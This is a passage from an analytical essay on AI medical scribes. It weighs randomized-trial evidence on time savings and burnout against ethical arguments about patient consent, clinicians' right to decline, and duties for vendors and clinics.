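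Randomized trials deal with some of these problems because chance decides who gets the scribe. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds in the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds a note. DAX did not significantly change the time per note. Burnout scores were about 7% better with either scribe than without one, but burnout was a secondary outcome, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the result.

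Doctors in the trial used their scribe in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of those assigned one never used it. The trial therefore measures the effect of a health system providing scribes, and probably understates the time saved in visits where doctors use them. Even so, the result is far from what vendors have promised. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft had advertised an average saving of five minutes per visit with DAX.

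Large totals can also make the saving look bigger than it is. Kaiser Permanente calculated that its Northern California doctors saved nearly 16,000 hours over 15 months. They used the scribe in about 2.5 million visits, so that is about 23 seconds a visit, the same as Nabla's saving at UCLA.

The Wisconsin trial found a clearer benefit. It randomly assigned 66 clinicians to get a scribe in one of three waves, six weeks apart, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Burnout fell by 20%, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, did not rise significantly. Clinicians spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. The trial's summary also reports that the scribe reduced work outside normal hours by half an hour, but that effect was no longer statistically significant once Afshar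 and Baumann excluded the most extreme 3% of observations.

*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a Duke University trial in which 160 volunteers tried two products in random order. Burnout scores improved with both, and one product saved about three minutes a day more than the other. The trial had no comparison group working without a scribe, so it is better evidence about which scribe to buy than about whether to buy one.

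Doctors in a randomized trial still know whether they have a scribe. A doctor who wanted one and got it may report feeling better partly for that reason, and a doctor still on the waiting list may feel worse. This affects self-reports, such as burnout surveys, much more than computer logs of time worked. For example, Olson's volunteers estimated that they saved almost an hour of after-hours work a week, but studies that used computer logs mostly found little or no change. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* reports little or no change in a controlled pilot, although clinicians in that pilot finished their notes about seven hours sooner after a visit.

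The scribe may still relieve burnout by making notes less tiring rather than much quicker. Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The volunteers in the burnout study rated the mental load of writing notes at 7.1 out of 10 before using the scribe and 4.5 after. But employers should not count on the same result everywhere. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled earlier studies, estimated where burnout results from a new setting would probably fall, and that range includes no improvement.

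### Where a recording differs from dictation

The associations' own brief shows a weakness in the dictation analogy. They argued that patients should not get recordings because this material "does not contain a practitioner's professional judgment". Dictation does contain that judgment, so a recording differs from dictation in the same way that it differs from the finished record.

A scribe changes what the clinic collects from the patient. If Mrs Pell's doctor had dictated a note after her visit, he or she might have left out the sentence about her husband's drinking. With the scribe, the clinic records that sentence in her own voice, and the doctor can remove it from the note only afterwards. The recording may not be "temporary" either. Whether the system keeps it depends on the setup, according to *always on the risk and reward of ambient listening ai in healthcare*, a warning to doctors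 from the malpractice insurer ProAssurance.

Scribes also often send this audio to outside servers. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* describes a California lawsuit in which this is one of the patients' complaints. Dictated tapes left the building too, as defenders of the analogy can fairly reply, but they did not contain the patient's side of the conversation.

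Unlike dictation after a visit, a scribe may also change the visit itself. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, found that they began to address the patient and the scribe at the same time. Some of this may help patients, who get to hear what the doctor has found, but it still changes the conversation.

An "administrative" purpose also does not settle whether a clinic should ask patients first. Patients would expect a practice to ask before filming consultations to train junior doctors, even though that use is internal too. The comparison with ordinary documentation aids works much better for AI drafting than for recording. If a doctor dictates a summary after the patient has left and a language model tidies it into a note, the patient has not been recorded, and the process is close to using older dictation software.

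### From offering the scribe to requiring it

The evidence gives employers good reason to offer scribes, but it is much less informative about clinicians who don't want one, because the studies mostly recruited people who did. The Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians willing to use the technology. The burnout study and the Duke trial relied on volunteers, and most of the JAMA study's adopters had opted in.

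Requiring all clinicians to use a scribe often would probably not give them all the time savings that frequent users had in the JAMA study. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation time per eight scheduled hours, compared with about 10 minutes for other adopters. The share who used it that often was 43% among those with usage data; the 32% given earlier counts 452 people without data as infrequent users. Doctors probably use a scribe most where it suits their work. Primary care clinicians saved 27 minutes on documentation and those in surgical specialties saved seven, and requiring surgeons to record every visit would not make their notes like those of a family doctor.

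Reluctant clinicians may also have objections that saving time does not address. Akula describes a Texas practice where two of 27 clinicians declined the scribe because they worried about the confidentiality of their conversations with patients. Their employer has a legitimate interest in prompt and accurate notes, but it gains little by overruling clinicians who already produce them by typing. It has a better case for overruling a doctor whose notes are always late, since colleagues and patients depend on those notes, but dictation or a human scribe might solve that problem too.

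The case for compelling patients is weaker, because refusals seem to take so little of a doctor's time. Only 22 patients declined in the Wisconsin trial, fewer than one in a thousand, and fewer than 10% declined at UCLA. Nabla's 23-second saving is an average that includes visits where the doctor left it off. If the whole saving came from the visits where it was on, it would be about 78 seconds a visit. If two of a doctor's 20 patients refused in a day, typing their notes would then add less than three minutes. The Texas practice accepts that extra time. A prompt at the start of each visit lets the patient decide, and nothing is recorded if the patient says no.

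A mandatory scribe is easier to defend when a specialist carries out long assessments and has a full waiting list. Writing up an hour of conversation by hand takes much longer than writing an ordinary clinic note, and leaves less time for other patients. The specialist who turned away Kobi Leins's child may have been in this position. None of these trials measured the time saved in such appointments, which could be many times more than 78 seconds. The practice could still offer a longer slot or a later date, so that the family would lose some time but still see a specialist.

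## The view that every recording needs consent that can be refused

Many professional bodies and ethicists treat a scribe differently from a keyboard because it captures a private conversation. On this view, a clinic needs the patient's permission to record, and that permission is valid only if the patient could have refused. The RACGP, the Australian GPs' college, tells doctors they must obtain consent before using a scribe. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026), which compared 74 official documents relevant to scribes, reports that the Medical Council of New Zealand also requires informed consent when a doctor uses AI to record a consultation.

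### Autonomy and confidentiality

The argument usually starts from autonomy. *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of Beauchamp and Childress's textbook on medical ethics, calls a choice autonomous if the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and the chapter requires only a substantial amount of both. Mrs Pell therefore needs to know that the phone will record her, roughly where her words will go, and that her doctor will still treat her if she refuses, but she doesn't need to know how a language model works.

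Respecting autonomy also takes more than leaving people alone because, as Beauchamp and Childress point out, many choices are possible only if someone else makes the options available. Here, refusing a recording is possible only if the doctor has time to type the notes.

The second argument is about confidentiality. Patients tell doctors things they tell nobody else, and a recording captures them before the doctor can use discretion. Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record* warns that patients who know about the recording may hold back, particularly about mental or sexual health. If so, the ability to refuse protects their medical care as well as their privacy, because they can have the scribe switched off and speak freely.

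Defenders of scribes can cite the lack of physical harm from a recording, but low physical risk does not settle whether a clinic should ask for consent. Beauchamp and Childress discuss another practice with little physical risk, in which some teaching hospitals let medical students practise pelvic examinations on women under anaesthesia, relying on the general consent form signed on admission. They think it ethically preferable to ask for specific consent, because some women regard the practice as a violation of their dignity and privacy. Recording a conversation is much less intrusive, but the example shows why a broad form signed at registration may not be enough.

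### When a condition becomes a threat

The American bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp placed influences on a scale from controlling to non-controlling. As *Paternalistic persuasion* explains, coercion is at the controlling end and means an intentional threat that the person cannot resist. Persuasion is at the other end, where a person hears reasons and freely accepts them. Manipulation covers everything in between, such as lying or slanting information. According to the definition quoted in *Autonomy and couples’ joint decision-making in healthcare*, it also includes changing a person's actual options without threatening them.

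A practice that tells a patient to accept the scribe or go elsewhere is applying pressure. To decide whether it is making a threat, philosophers compare the patient's position after refusing with a baseline. Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which is a threat when a robber says it but could be an offer when it comes from a company selling a life-saving drug.

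Choosing the baseline is the hard part. Robert Nozick, who set the terms of the modern debate in 1969, imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people would say the owner coerces the slave. The same problem could arise with scribes on a far smaller scale. If nearly every clinic comes to insist on recording, a patient whom one clinic turns away for refusing will be no worse off than patients usually are, but that would not show that the clinic was entitled to insist.

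Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the usual starting point today, uses a moral baseline: a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable choice but to accept. Steel and Wendler (2022), in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, illustrate the first requirement with two dinners. If a charity worker demands a bottle of wine before serving a government-funded meal to someone who qualifies for it, the worker is making a threat, because that person has a right to the meal. Someone who invites an acquaintance to dinner on the same condition is only making an offer.

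A clinic that refuses care to a patient who declines a recording is threatening her if it owes her care without the recording. If it does not owe her that care, the recording is a condition of its offer. An emergency department owes a patient treatment, and she has nowhere else to go, so making treatment depend on a recording would be coercive. A hospital that has a patient's cancer results owes her an explanation of them, with or without a scribe. A Kaiser member has paid for care within the network and has a strong claim to it.

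New patients of a specialist, like those the Melbourne psychiatrist sent elsewhere, have a weaker claim. If specialists may choose their patients, the condition looks more like the private dinner. Kobi Leins's family was somewhere in between, because the practice had already booked the appointment and held a deposit. Under the second part of the test, a GP who wrongly turns away a patient in a city full of GPs has threatened her but probably hasn't coerced her, because she can easily go to another.

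The two sides disagree most about what a clinic owes its patients, which Wertheimer's test does not settle. People who see the scribe as ordinary equipment think patients have a right to care as the clinic provides it, scribe included. Steel and Wendler give this view some support, since nearly all care comes with conditions, such as arriving on time or wearing a mask, and these do not make consent involuntary. They argue that researchers may even require trial participants to give leftover samples for unrelated future studies. The US research regulator calls this requirement coercive when the trial might benefit the participant.

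That argument is less useful to a clinic that wants to require recording, because it relies on nobody having a right to join a trial, whereas many patients do have a right to care. Steel and Wendler also endorse a condition most clearly when it serves one ethical aim without harming another. Compulsory recording saves a doctor's time but somewhat weakens confidentiality, and they leave open how to settle such conflicts. A clinic would find it even harder to justify requiring patients to accept secondary use, which does nothing for the visit itself.

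Gauthier objects in *Just Bargains* that Wertheimer pays too little attention to why a person has so few options. A patient with gangrene must choose between amputation and death, but the surgeon did not create that choice and could not remove it. Other hard choices result from how people have arranged things. A patient may have to choose between a recorded visit now and one with typed notes in seven weeks because of a schedule that the clinic can change.

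Wertheimer himself accepts that employers should not be allowed to offer jobs in return for sex. Banning such proposals does not reduce employers' need for workers, so they still hire, on fairer terms. Similar reasoning suggests that most clinics would keep seeing patients if they could not make recording a condition of care. It is less convincing for a specialist who could not see as many patients without the scribe.

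### How patient XY gave way

Consent can fail without anyone making a threat. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, analyse the hypothetical case of XY, a patient about to see a new physician, Dr M. XY wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms, but doesn't want audio evidence of using them. According to the consent form, refusing the scribe will not affect care in a normal visit, so XY declines in writing.

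XY has made a good decision, with time to think and a clear reason, but the clinic fails to act on it. When XY arrives, the medical assistant says that the scribe is already in wide use and that "most patients consent". XY mentions the promise on the form, but the assistant doesn't know how the visit would go ahead without the scribe and asks Dr M to explain. The clinic's form gave patients a right to refuse, but the clinic hadn't told its staff what to do when someone used it.

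The remark about other patients may well be true, but it gives XY no information about the recording and makes refusal seem odd. Gerke and Simon say that it presents the scribe as the default, as if XY had to opt out, although XY had never opted in. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* separates influences that assist a patient's decision from those that illegitimately control it. Explaining how long the clinic keeps the audio would have assisted XY's decision, but the assistant's remark seems useful only for deciding whether to do what other patients do.

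Dr M then says, "I rely on this technology to do my documentation and dictation now", and asks whether XY has a specific concern. Gerke and Simon criticize the question because it makes XY challenge a physician's authority and suggests that there is nothing to worry about. XY's concern is drug use, so an honest answer would also mean raising the subject with a stranger just to justify not being recorded. XY could have given a vaguer answer, but that is difficult for someone who already feels awkward.

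XY hesitates and then agrees. Gerke and Simon think a patient in this position may consent because they fear the doctor will otherwise find them difficult or take their symptoms less seriously. The pressure is worse for patients who find medical information hard to follow, come from a culture that values deference to authority, or can't see another doctor because of their insurance or lack of transport.

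Dr M never threatens to withhold care, so XY was probably not coerced under Wertheimer's test. But the form included a promise of a normal visit, and staff left XY unsure whether that promise still held. Beauchamp and Childress describe a more extreme case in which a patient with back pain prefers a brace but is psychologically unable to refuse the only suitable surgeon in her city. They conclude that she is not competent to make that one decision. XY's consent might be valid under Wertheimer's test but fall well short of the freedom from control that Beauchamp and Childress require.

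Finally, Dr M orders the routine screening tests and asks whether XY has any other questions, and XY says no. The note will look complete. Dr M cannot know that the visit missed the problem XY most wanted to discuss, or that XY might have raised it if Dr M had spent ten minutes typing.

### What good consent looks like

California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) gives clinics a script that would have helped XY. Before recording, the clinician explains that an AI tool will listen and draft the note, that the clinician will check it, and that refusing will not affect the patient's care that day. The clinician then asks for permission to record this visit. If the patient declines, the clinician does not ask why, and the suggested reply is "No problem at all. We'll continue without the recording." The clinician notes the answer in the chart, also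 asks anyone else in the room for permission, and stops recording at once if anyone withdraws consent. The guide was written for a state that requires everyone's agreement, and under it a sign on the wall is not a substitute for asking.

The script still leaves out the vendor, how long the audio is kept, and any secondary use. UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, covers most of these details on its patient page. It tells patients that they can refuse or pause the scribe at any time, and that the system deletes recordings within 30 days and does not use them for research or training. A clinic could send patients a page like this before the visit and keep the spoken question short.

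Clinics also have to decide how often to ask for consent. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, a campaign group unconnected with the software company Epic), wants clinics to ask more than once, separately from other paperwork, and to let patients change their minds. She says in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) that asking once every ten years is not enough. A factsheet from the Australian rural doctors' college, ACRRM (2025), suggests a lighter routine, with a full explanation at the first use and posters as reminders afterwards.

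Spoken consent is the most common method, according to *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025), a study of 18 clinicians and 103 patients in New York. It lets patients ask questions just before the recording starts, but it makes refusing harder. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one physician asked. Patients can receive a written form at home, where nobody is waiting for an answer, and XY had no trouble refusing on paper. But many people sign forms without reading them, so a signature is better proof that a patient agreed than that she understood. The privacy commissioner of Saskatchewan in Canada expects written consent, and the RACGP notes that some indemnity insurers in Australia advise it.

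Standing consent, which a patient gives once for all later visits, saves repetition. It suits someone who sees the same doctor every month about blood pressure, but not if she wants to talk about her marriage at one of those visits. The vendor may also have changed the product since she signed. Asking at each visit avoids both problems but takes more time and can become a formality.

Lawrence and colleagues recommend informing patients before the visit and confirming consent in the room. They also suggest letting patients accept the scribe for some kinds of visit and not others. For the two-step process to work, a refusal given before the visit has to stand. A clinic could sensibly honor a refusal until the patient changes it, but treat consent as covering only one visit. Research ethics has a precedent for treating agreement and refusal differently. Beauchamp and Childress report that a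 US advisory commission wanted stronger evidence of competence from people agreeing to most research than from people objecting to it.

Even after consenting to recording for a visit, patients sometimes ask the doctor to switch the scribe off partway through. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* recommends a visible pause control and a clear sign that the device is recording.

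An opt-out system is easier to run but harder to justify. Beauchamp and Childress accept opt-out HIV testing, which can lead patients to treatment and protect their partners, though they want clinics to notify patients. They would require more of opt-out organ donation, including vigorous efforts to make sure people understand their options and an easy way to refuse. A poster about a scribe does little to help patients understand their options or refuse, and patients gain much less from a scribe than from an HIV diagnosis.

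A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out that some patients on a ward probably lack the capacity to consent, for example because of dementia or delirium. The hospital would have to leave the scribe off for these patients unless a representative agreed.

### What clinicians may decline

Employers can attach many conditions to a job without coercing anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats firing workers who shirk as an ordinary part of employment. A hospital can likewise set rules for notes and ban AI scribes that its security staff have not approved. A doctor may dislike these rules, but she has no right to a job without them.

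She has a much stronger claim to refuse an instruction that conflicts with her duty to a patient. An employer cannot consent on a patient's behalf, so it cannot properly order her to record someone who has said no. She also needs some freedom not to suggest the scribe. One doctor told Lawrence and colleagues about a patient with a heavy accent who asked whether the software would understand him. The doctor didn't know and left it off. Requiring clinicians to record a fixed share of visits would discourage this kind of judgement.

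Clinicians have a professional duty to seek consent, but they may be unable to fulfill it. Beauchamp and Childress say that professionals must disclose information and check that patients understand it. A Kaiser therapist who doesn't know how the vendor handles recordings cannot do this, and can reasonably decline to ask for consent until someone tells her. Atiku found that official guidance relies on clinicians to catch mistakes in the scribe's draft note, but contains much less about giving them time to do so. A doctor who has to answer for the note can likewise fairly insist on time to check it or on writing it herself.

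Other objections concern the clinician's own work or conscience. The RACGP says that writing notes may help a GP think through a case, and that nobody yet knows what happens when software writes them instead. That uncertainty is a good reason to let a doctor keep typing, but not to stop her colleagues from using a scribe. A therapist may also think it wrong to hand patients' words to a company. Conscientious refusal in medicine is most troubling when it leaves a patient without treatment. An employer can usually accommodate a clinician who refuses a scribe, because the patient still gets treatment and a typed note.

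Clinicians may also object to being recorded. UCSF tells patients that they generally may not make their own recordings, partly because California law protects the privacy of staff. If doctors have a privacy interest in what they say to patients, they still have it when their employer makes the recording. The employer has a stronger reason to record than a curious patient does, but little reason to make doctors accept long storage or secondary use of recordings of their voices.

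The baseline test also applies to the claim that Kaiser managers recommend the scribe to therapists who face discipline over late notes. Whether this recommendation is an offer or a threat depends mostly on the therapist's schedule. If she had enough time to write her notes and the discipline would be fair anyway, the scribe is an extra option and the recommendation is an offer. If her schedule leaves no reasonable time for notes, the employer has already given her less than it owes, and "use the scribe or face discipline" is a threat.

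### Time, fatigue and slower care

One physician told Lawrence and colleagues that explaining the scribe and asking for consent wastes time "when you are counting every second of a visit". The complaint has some force, because the 87-word California script takes about 35 seconds to say. That is nearly half of the 78 seconds or so that the better UCLA scribe may have saved per recorded visit. Sending the explanation in advance would reduce the conversation to a sentence or two.

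Repeated requests may also tire patients, and another physician found that asking made some of them suspicious. This is a fair criticism of long disclosures at every visit. Beauchamp and Childress stress that having a right to choose does not oblige a patient to use it. A patient who says "whatever you normally do, doctor" can decline the details, but the clinic should still tell her that the scribe is optional. Patients become less willing to agree when they learn more, but that is hardly a reason to tell them less.

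The most serious objection is that someone has to write the notes when a patient refuses. Atiku found that few official documents say who will do this or whether the appointment should be longer. If the clinic makes no plan, the doctor does the extra work in the evening, which gives her a reason to pressure the next patient, as Dr M did. There should usually be little extra work. Lawrence and colleagues cite a Kaiser evaluation in California in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused, though clinics there sometimes relied on signs to inform patients, so some may not have realized they could refuse.

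Refusing can still mean somewhat slower care. Ontario's privacy commissioner requires clinics to give people who refuse the "same or similar level of care". That standard seems to allow for a doctor who looks at the screen more or a visit that runs a few minutes over, but it rules out a seven-week wait.

Long specialist assessments are the hardest case for this view. Beauchamp and Childress accept that others may restrict a person's choice when it requires a scarce resource that nobody can fund, and a specialist's time may sometimes be such a resource. Before relying on that exception, the specialist could try dictating a summary after the patient leaves, which would probably save much of the time.

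## The view that individual consent cannot protect people here

A better script would have helped XY say no, but some critics think that even a perfect one would protect patients very little. A patient depends on the doctor who is asking for her consent. She cannot inspect the software, and neither she nor the doctor can foresee what a company will do with her words in five years. Her consent lets the clinic use the scribe, but it does not make the scribe accurate or the vendor careful.

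Critics who share this premise disagree about what to do. Some would refuse scribes altogether or keep them out of settings such as therapy. Others would let clinics use them but place duties on the companies that sell them and the institutions that buy them.

### Where consent runs out

In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill limits the role of consent to giving reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Even this can fail for people who depend on others, because they may understand a request and still be unable to refuse it. O'Neill mentions prisoners and soldiers, but the description also fits the Irish petitioner who needed test results.

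Consent also covers less than people tend to assume. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill says the parents were right, because agreeing to one thing does not mean agreeing to whatever follows from it. Mrs Pell agreed to a scribe that would help with the notes. She has not agreed to let the vendor train software on her visit, even if the vendor's contract clearly allows it.

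Listing every possible use on a form does not solve the problem, because the list has no natural end and patients will stop reading. O'Neill would give patients a short, accurate explanation, let them ask for more, and let them change their minds. This works fairly well for recording, which a patient can stop halfway through, but badly for training AI, because a company cannot easily remove a patient's words from a model already trained on them.

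O'Neill also rejects the idea that medicine always needs consent. Mrs Pell's brother never agreed to have his heart attack mentioned in her record, and doctors could hardly take a family history if they had to ask every relative first. *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) describes consent as a way of waiving existing duties and rights. If so, consent cannot be a patient's main protection, because the power to waive a vendor's duties does little for her when the vendor owes her very little.

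The American law professor Daniel Solove raised similar doubts about consent to the use of personal data in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He argued that such consent is often not meaningful, but that paternalistic rules deny people a choice even more directly. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he calls most privacy consent a fiction. Few people read privacy notices, and even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with the data.

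Solove adds that clearer consent can backfire, because an organization with documented consent may use the data more boldly. In a clinic, the record of consent may also be false. Digital Rights Watch gives an anonymous account from a father who found out during his young son's appointment that the GP was talking to an AI scribe. The GP had not asked for consent, but the note said that the father had given it.

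### Refusing the scribe

The linguist Emily Bender declined an AI scribe that her physical therapist's office was trying out. In *Why you should refuse to let your doctor record you*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) give nine reasons for refusing. Several concern things that no patient can check during an appointment, such as the vendor's security, its future uses of the data, and whether the software understands some accents worse than others. Bender and Muldowney also question whether an appointment leaves enough time to explain all this.

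One of their less familiar reasons concerns interpreters. Physicians who work with interpreters told them that doctors who are used to scribes slip into technical terms to get the right words into the note, and the interpreter can't tell whether to translate those terms. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the study of 17 family physicians who began speaking to the patient and the scribe at the same time.

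Bender and Muldowney also argue that patients can achieve more by refusing together. If most patients refused, hospitals would struggle to claim that scribes save time, so they would find it harder to give each clinician more patients. Refusing would then protect other people's appointments as well as the patient's own data.

This plan needs many more patients to refuse than do now. A single refusal doesn't change the schedule, and the patient who refuses has to put up with the awkwardness. Patients who depend most on their doctors are the least able to refuse, although they would benefit if others did. Judging by the JAMA study, the extra workload that Bender and Muldowney predict has not appeared on average.

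An obvious objection to refusing is that it deprives other people of a benefit. This objection is weak against a single patient, because typing her note takes the doctor only a minute or two. It is much stronger against mass refusal, which would work by eliminating the savings. Doctors who feel less exhausted with a scribe would go back to typing in the evening to prevent something their employers might never do. Bender and Muldowney answer that the relief is temporary at best and gives employers a reason to increase doctors' workload.

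O'Neill's discussion of vaccination helps show when refusing is unfair to others. Parents who refuse a vaccine can rely on other people's vaccinated children for protection, until so many refuse that babies too young for the vaccine are at risk. A patient who refuses a scribe puts nobody at risk in this way. If enough refusals did keep caseloads down, the free riders would be the patients who accepted the recording and still got an unhurried appointment.

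Many therapists make a narrower case, for keeping scribes out of their own sessions. Leanna Fortunato of the American Psychological Association told Proof News that therapists worry about how much patients reveal in nearly an hour and how sensitive it is. Linda Michaels, a psychologist who co-founded an advocacy group for therapists, points out that a therapist might write only a few sentences after a traditional session. A scribe therefore captures much that nobody would otherwise have written down. Proof News had earlier found a telehealth platform training an AI model on de-identified therapy sessions, and one patient's transcripts came out in court.

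Trust also matters more directly in therapy than in most medicine, because talking is the treatment. A patient who says less about her knee because she is being recorded may still get the right X-ray, but a therapist has less to work with when a patient holds back. The next section covers how often patients say they would hold back if recorded.

These reasons support leaving the scribe off by default in therapy, but a complete ban is harder to defend. Some patients prefer a therapist who isn't taking notes, and a ban would overrule them. Several US states allow AI to record therapy only if the patient agrees.

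### Duties for vendors and clinics

The other response starts from the fact that people outside the room make many of the decisions that affect a patient's record. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, argue that a scribe selects and rearranges what people said, and so helps determine what later doctors will believe about the patient. Vendors advertise, for example, that their products leave out small talk. A designer Mrs Pell will never meet may have influenced whether her remark about sleeping badly counts as small talk or as a symptom.

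Ursin and Salloch accept that doctors have always left small talk out of their notes. They worry more that doctors and patients will gradually stop saying things the software does not keep. They say that scribes lack intentions and that their influence depends on designers and institutions, although the word "agent" could suggest that the software is responsible. Duties should therefore fall on designers and institutions too, not only on the doctor who signs the note.

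Ursin and Salloch also call scribes a "tech-fix", meaning a technical solution that doesn't address the cause of a problem. A scribe makes heavy documentation easier to bear without reducing the amount that hospitals and insurers demand. They would still accept a scribe if its overall benefits justified it. They recommend designs that support the doctor's reasoning, keep the doctor in control of the record, preserve the patient's own account, and suit the setting, for instance by using tighter defaults in psychiatry.

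Ursin and Salloch's most distinctive proposal is a "contestability window", a limited period in which the patient's words remain available for checking the note before the system deletes them. This would temporarily preserve the evidence about Mrs Pell's arm that quick deletion destroys. The transcript might also help her remember the doctor's advice, since patients immediately forget up to 80% of medical information. Because storage has risks too, they would keep the transcript only if the patient agrees, so their scheme still includes consent.

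Digital Rights Watch found evidence that patients cannot inspect scribes for themselves. It wrote to seven vendors about their data practices and AI models, and two replied. Six of the seven are Australian, and none of those six publicly names the model its product uses. The group also looked for the privacy policies of 60 clinics and found that 13 had none on their websites. Another clinic's online form would not let patients book unless they consented, and a waiting-room poster told them that "by reading this, you understand that your consent is being given".

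The group wants "shared accountability". Doctors would remain responsible for the final note, but vendors would have to show that a scribe is safe, accurate and secure before selling it, and publish how well it handles different accents. Clinics would regularly audit notes and track errors. The burden now falls mainly on doctors. One GP told the group that their insurer had warned that an AI error would be no defence. Tom Sulston, head of policy at Digital Rights Watch, complains in its *Regulators must step in to protect patients from AI Scribes* (2026) that doctors end up "marking the homework of an AI bot".

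This division of work makes sense because a vendor can test its product on thousands of conversations, which no patient or family doctor can do. O'Neill argues similarly that in public health, households cannot each choose their own standard of water purity, so somebody has to set one for everyone. Accuracy standards for scribes are much the same, since Mrs Pell cannot pick a better model for her appointment. Recording is different, because her doctor can switch it off for her and leave it on for the next patient.

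Solove's own proposal combines duties with a weaker form of consent. A yes would permit only limited uses of the data, and the organization would have to:

- ask in a way that suits the risk
- avoid uses that people would not reasonably expect
- put people's interests before its own
- avoid exposing them, or society, to unreasonable risk.

Mrs Pell would reasonably expect a scribe to produce a note, but she probably would not expect her visit to help develop a new product. A line in the privacy notice therefore could not authorize that use, even if she had ticked a box.

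People who otherwise favour this approach disagree about de-identified data. Digital Rights Watch wants separate consent before a vendor uses it, because someone with a rare condition may be recognizable without a name. O'Neill thinks general consent with proper safeguards is enough for research on anonymized data, since much of the data is old and many people can benefit. Vendors have a weaker claim to that exception, because the patients are still in the room and easy to ask, and much of the benefit may go to the company.

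### Agreeing terms together

Clinicians, unlike patients, can bargain as a group. Solove notes that European data-protection guidance rarely accepts employees' consent to their employer's demands for data, because the employer has so much more power. A union reduces that imbalance. A therapist who quietly leaves the scribe off cannot stop management from raising caseloads across the clinic, but a union contract could guarantee everyone time to write notes and prohibit discipline for not using the software.

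Bargaining could therefore protect caseloads, as Bender and Muldowney want, without taking the scribe away from clinicians who like it. That protection depends on binding terms, which the Kaiser union has been seeking. It also leaves out many doctors without a union, including those who own their practices.

Patients would often gain from such a union contract, since a therapist who has time to type notes can accept a patient's refusal. But a union represents its members, not patients, and it might settle for better pay and let the vendor store patients' recordings for years. Digital Rights Watch points out that patients have no control over the main contract, which is between the clinic and the vendor. It suggests a consultative body, which would let patients comment on a deal but not delay it.

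### When medicine goes ahead without asking

Medicine already does some things without individual consent, and a clinic might argue that using AI scribes should be one of them. The closest case is quality improvement, such as introducing a new checklist and measuring whether infections fall. HHS, the US health department, says in its guidance that projects limited to delivering care and measuring performance are not research, so the federal research rules do not require an ethics board's review or the consent of patients or staff.

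A clinic that installs a scribe and measures the time it saves seems to fit this description. If so, the clinic is exempt from the research rules, but it still has a duty of confidentiality and must follow laws on recording. The exemption fits a vendor's own projects poorly, since developing a product is not delivering care. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* lists funding from bodies with a commercial interest in the results as one of the features that separate research from quality improvement.

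Research itself can sometimes go ahead without consent. A study of thousands of old records, for example, may be impossible if researchers have to trace every patient. According to the pages of CHOP, a children's hospital in Philadelphia, and Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure*, an ethics board can waive consent if it finds and documents that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk
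2. researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver
3. they need any identifiable information in that form
4. the waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare
5. participants will receive further information afterwards, where appropriate.

The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, has adopted five matching criteria for minimal-risk clinical studies.

Asking patients for consent to use a scribe is clearly practicable. It takes about half a minute, and clinics in the Wisconsin trial did it at thousands of visits. A specialist may find it hard to accommodate patients who say no, but can still ask them.

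Whether the risk is minimal depends on the visit. UNMC's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization* gives the standard definition, under which risk is minimal if the harm researchers expect is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations. Recording a blood-pressure check may well meet that definition. A leaked recording of a therapy session could do far more damage, and a wrong diagnosis in the note could affect treatment for years.

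The other conditions for a waiver give mixed results. A scribe needs the patient's identity to write a note, but a vendor could often develop its software without names. Telling patients afterwards would be easy. Turning them away for refusing would harm their welfare, and a waiver would be a strange justification, since it excuses researchers from asking for consent and is not an instruction to overrule a refusal.

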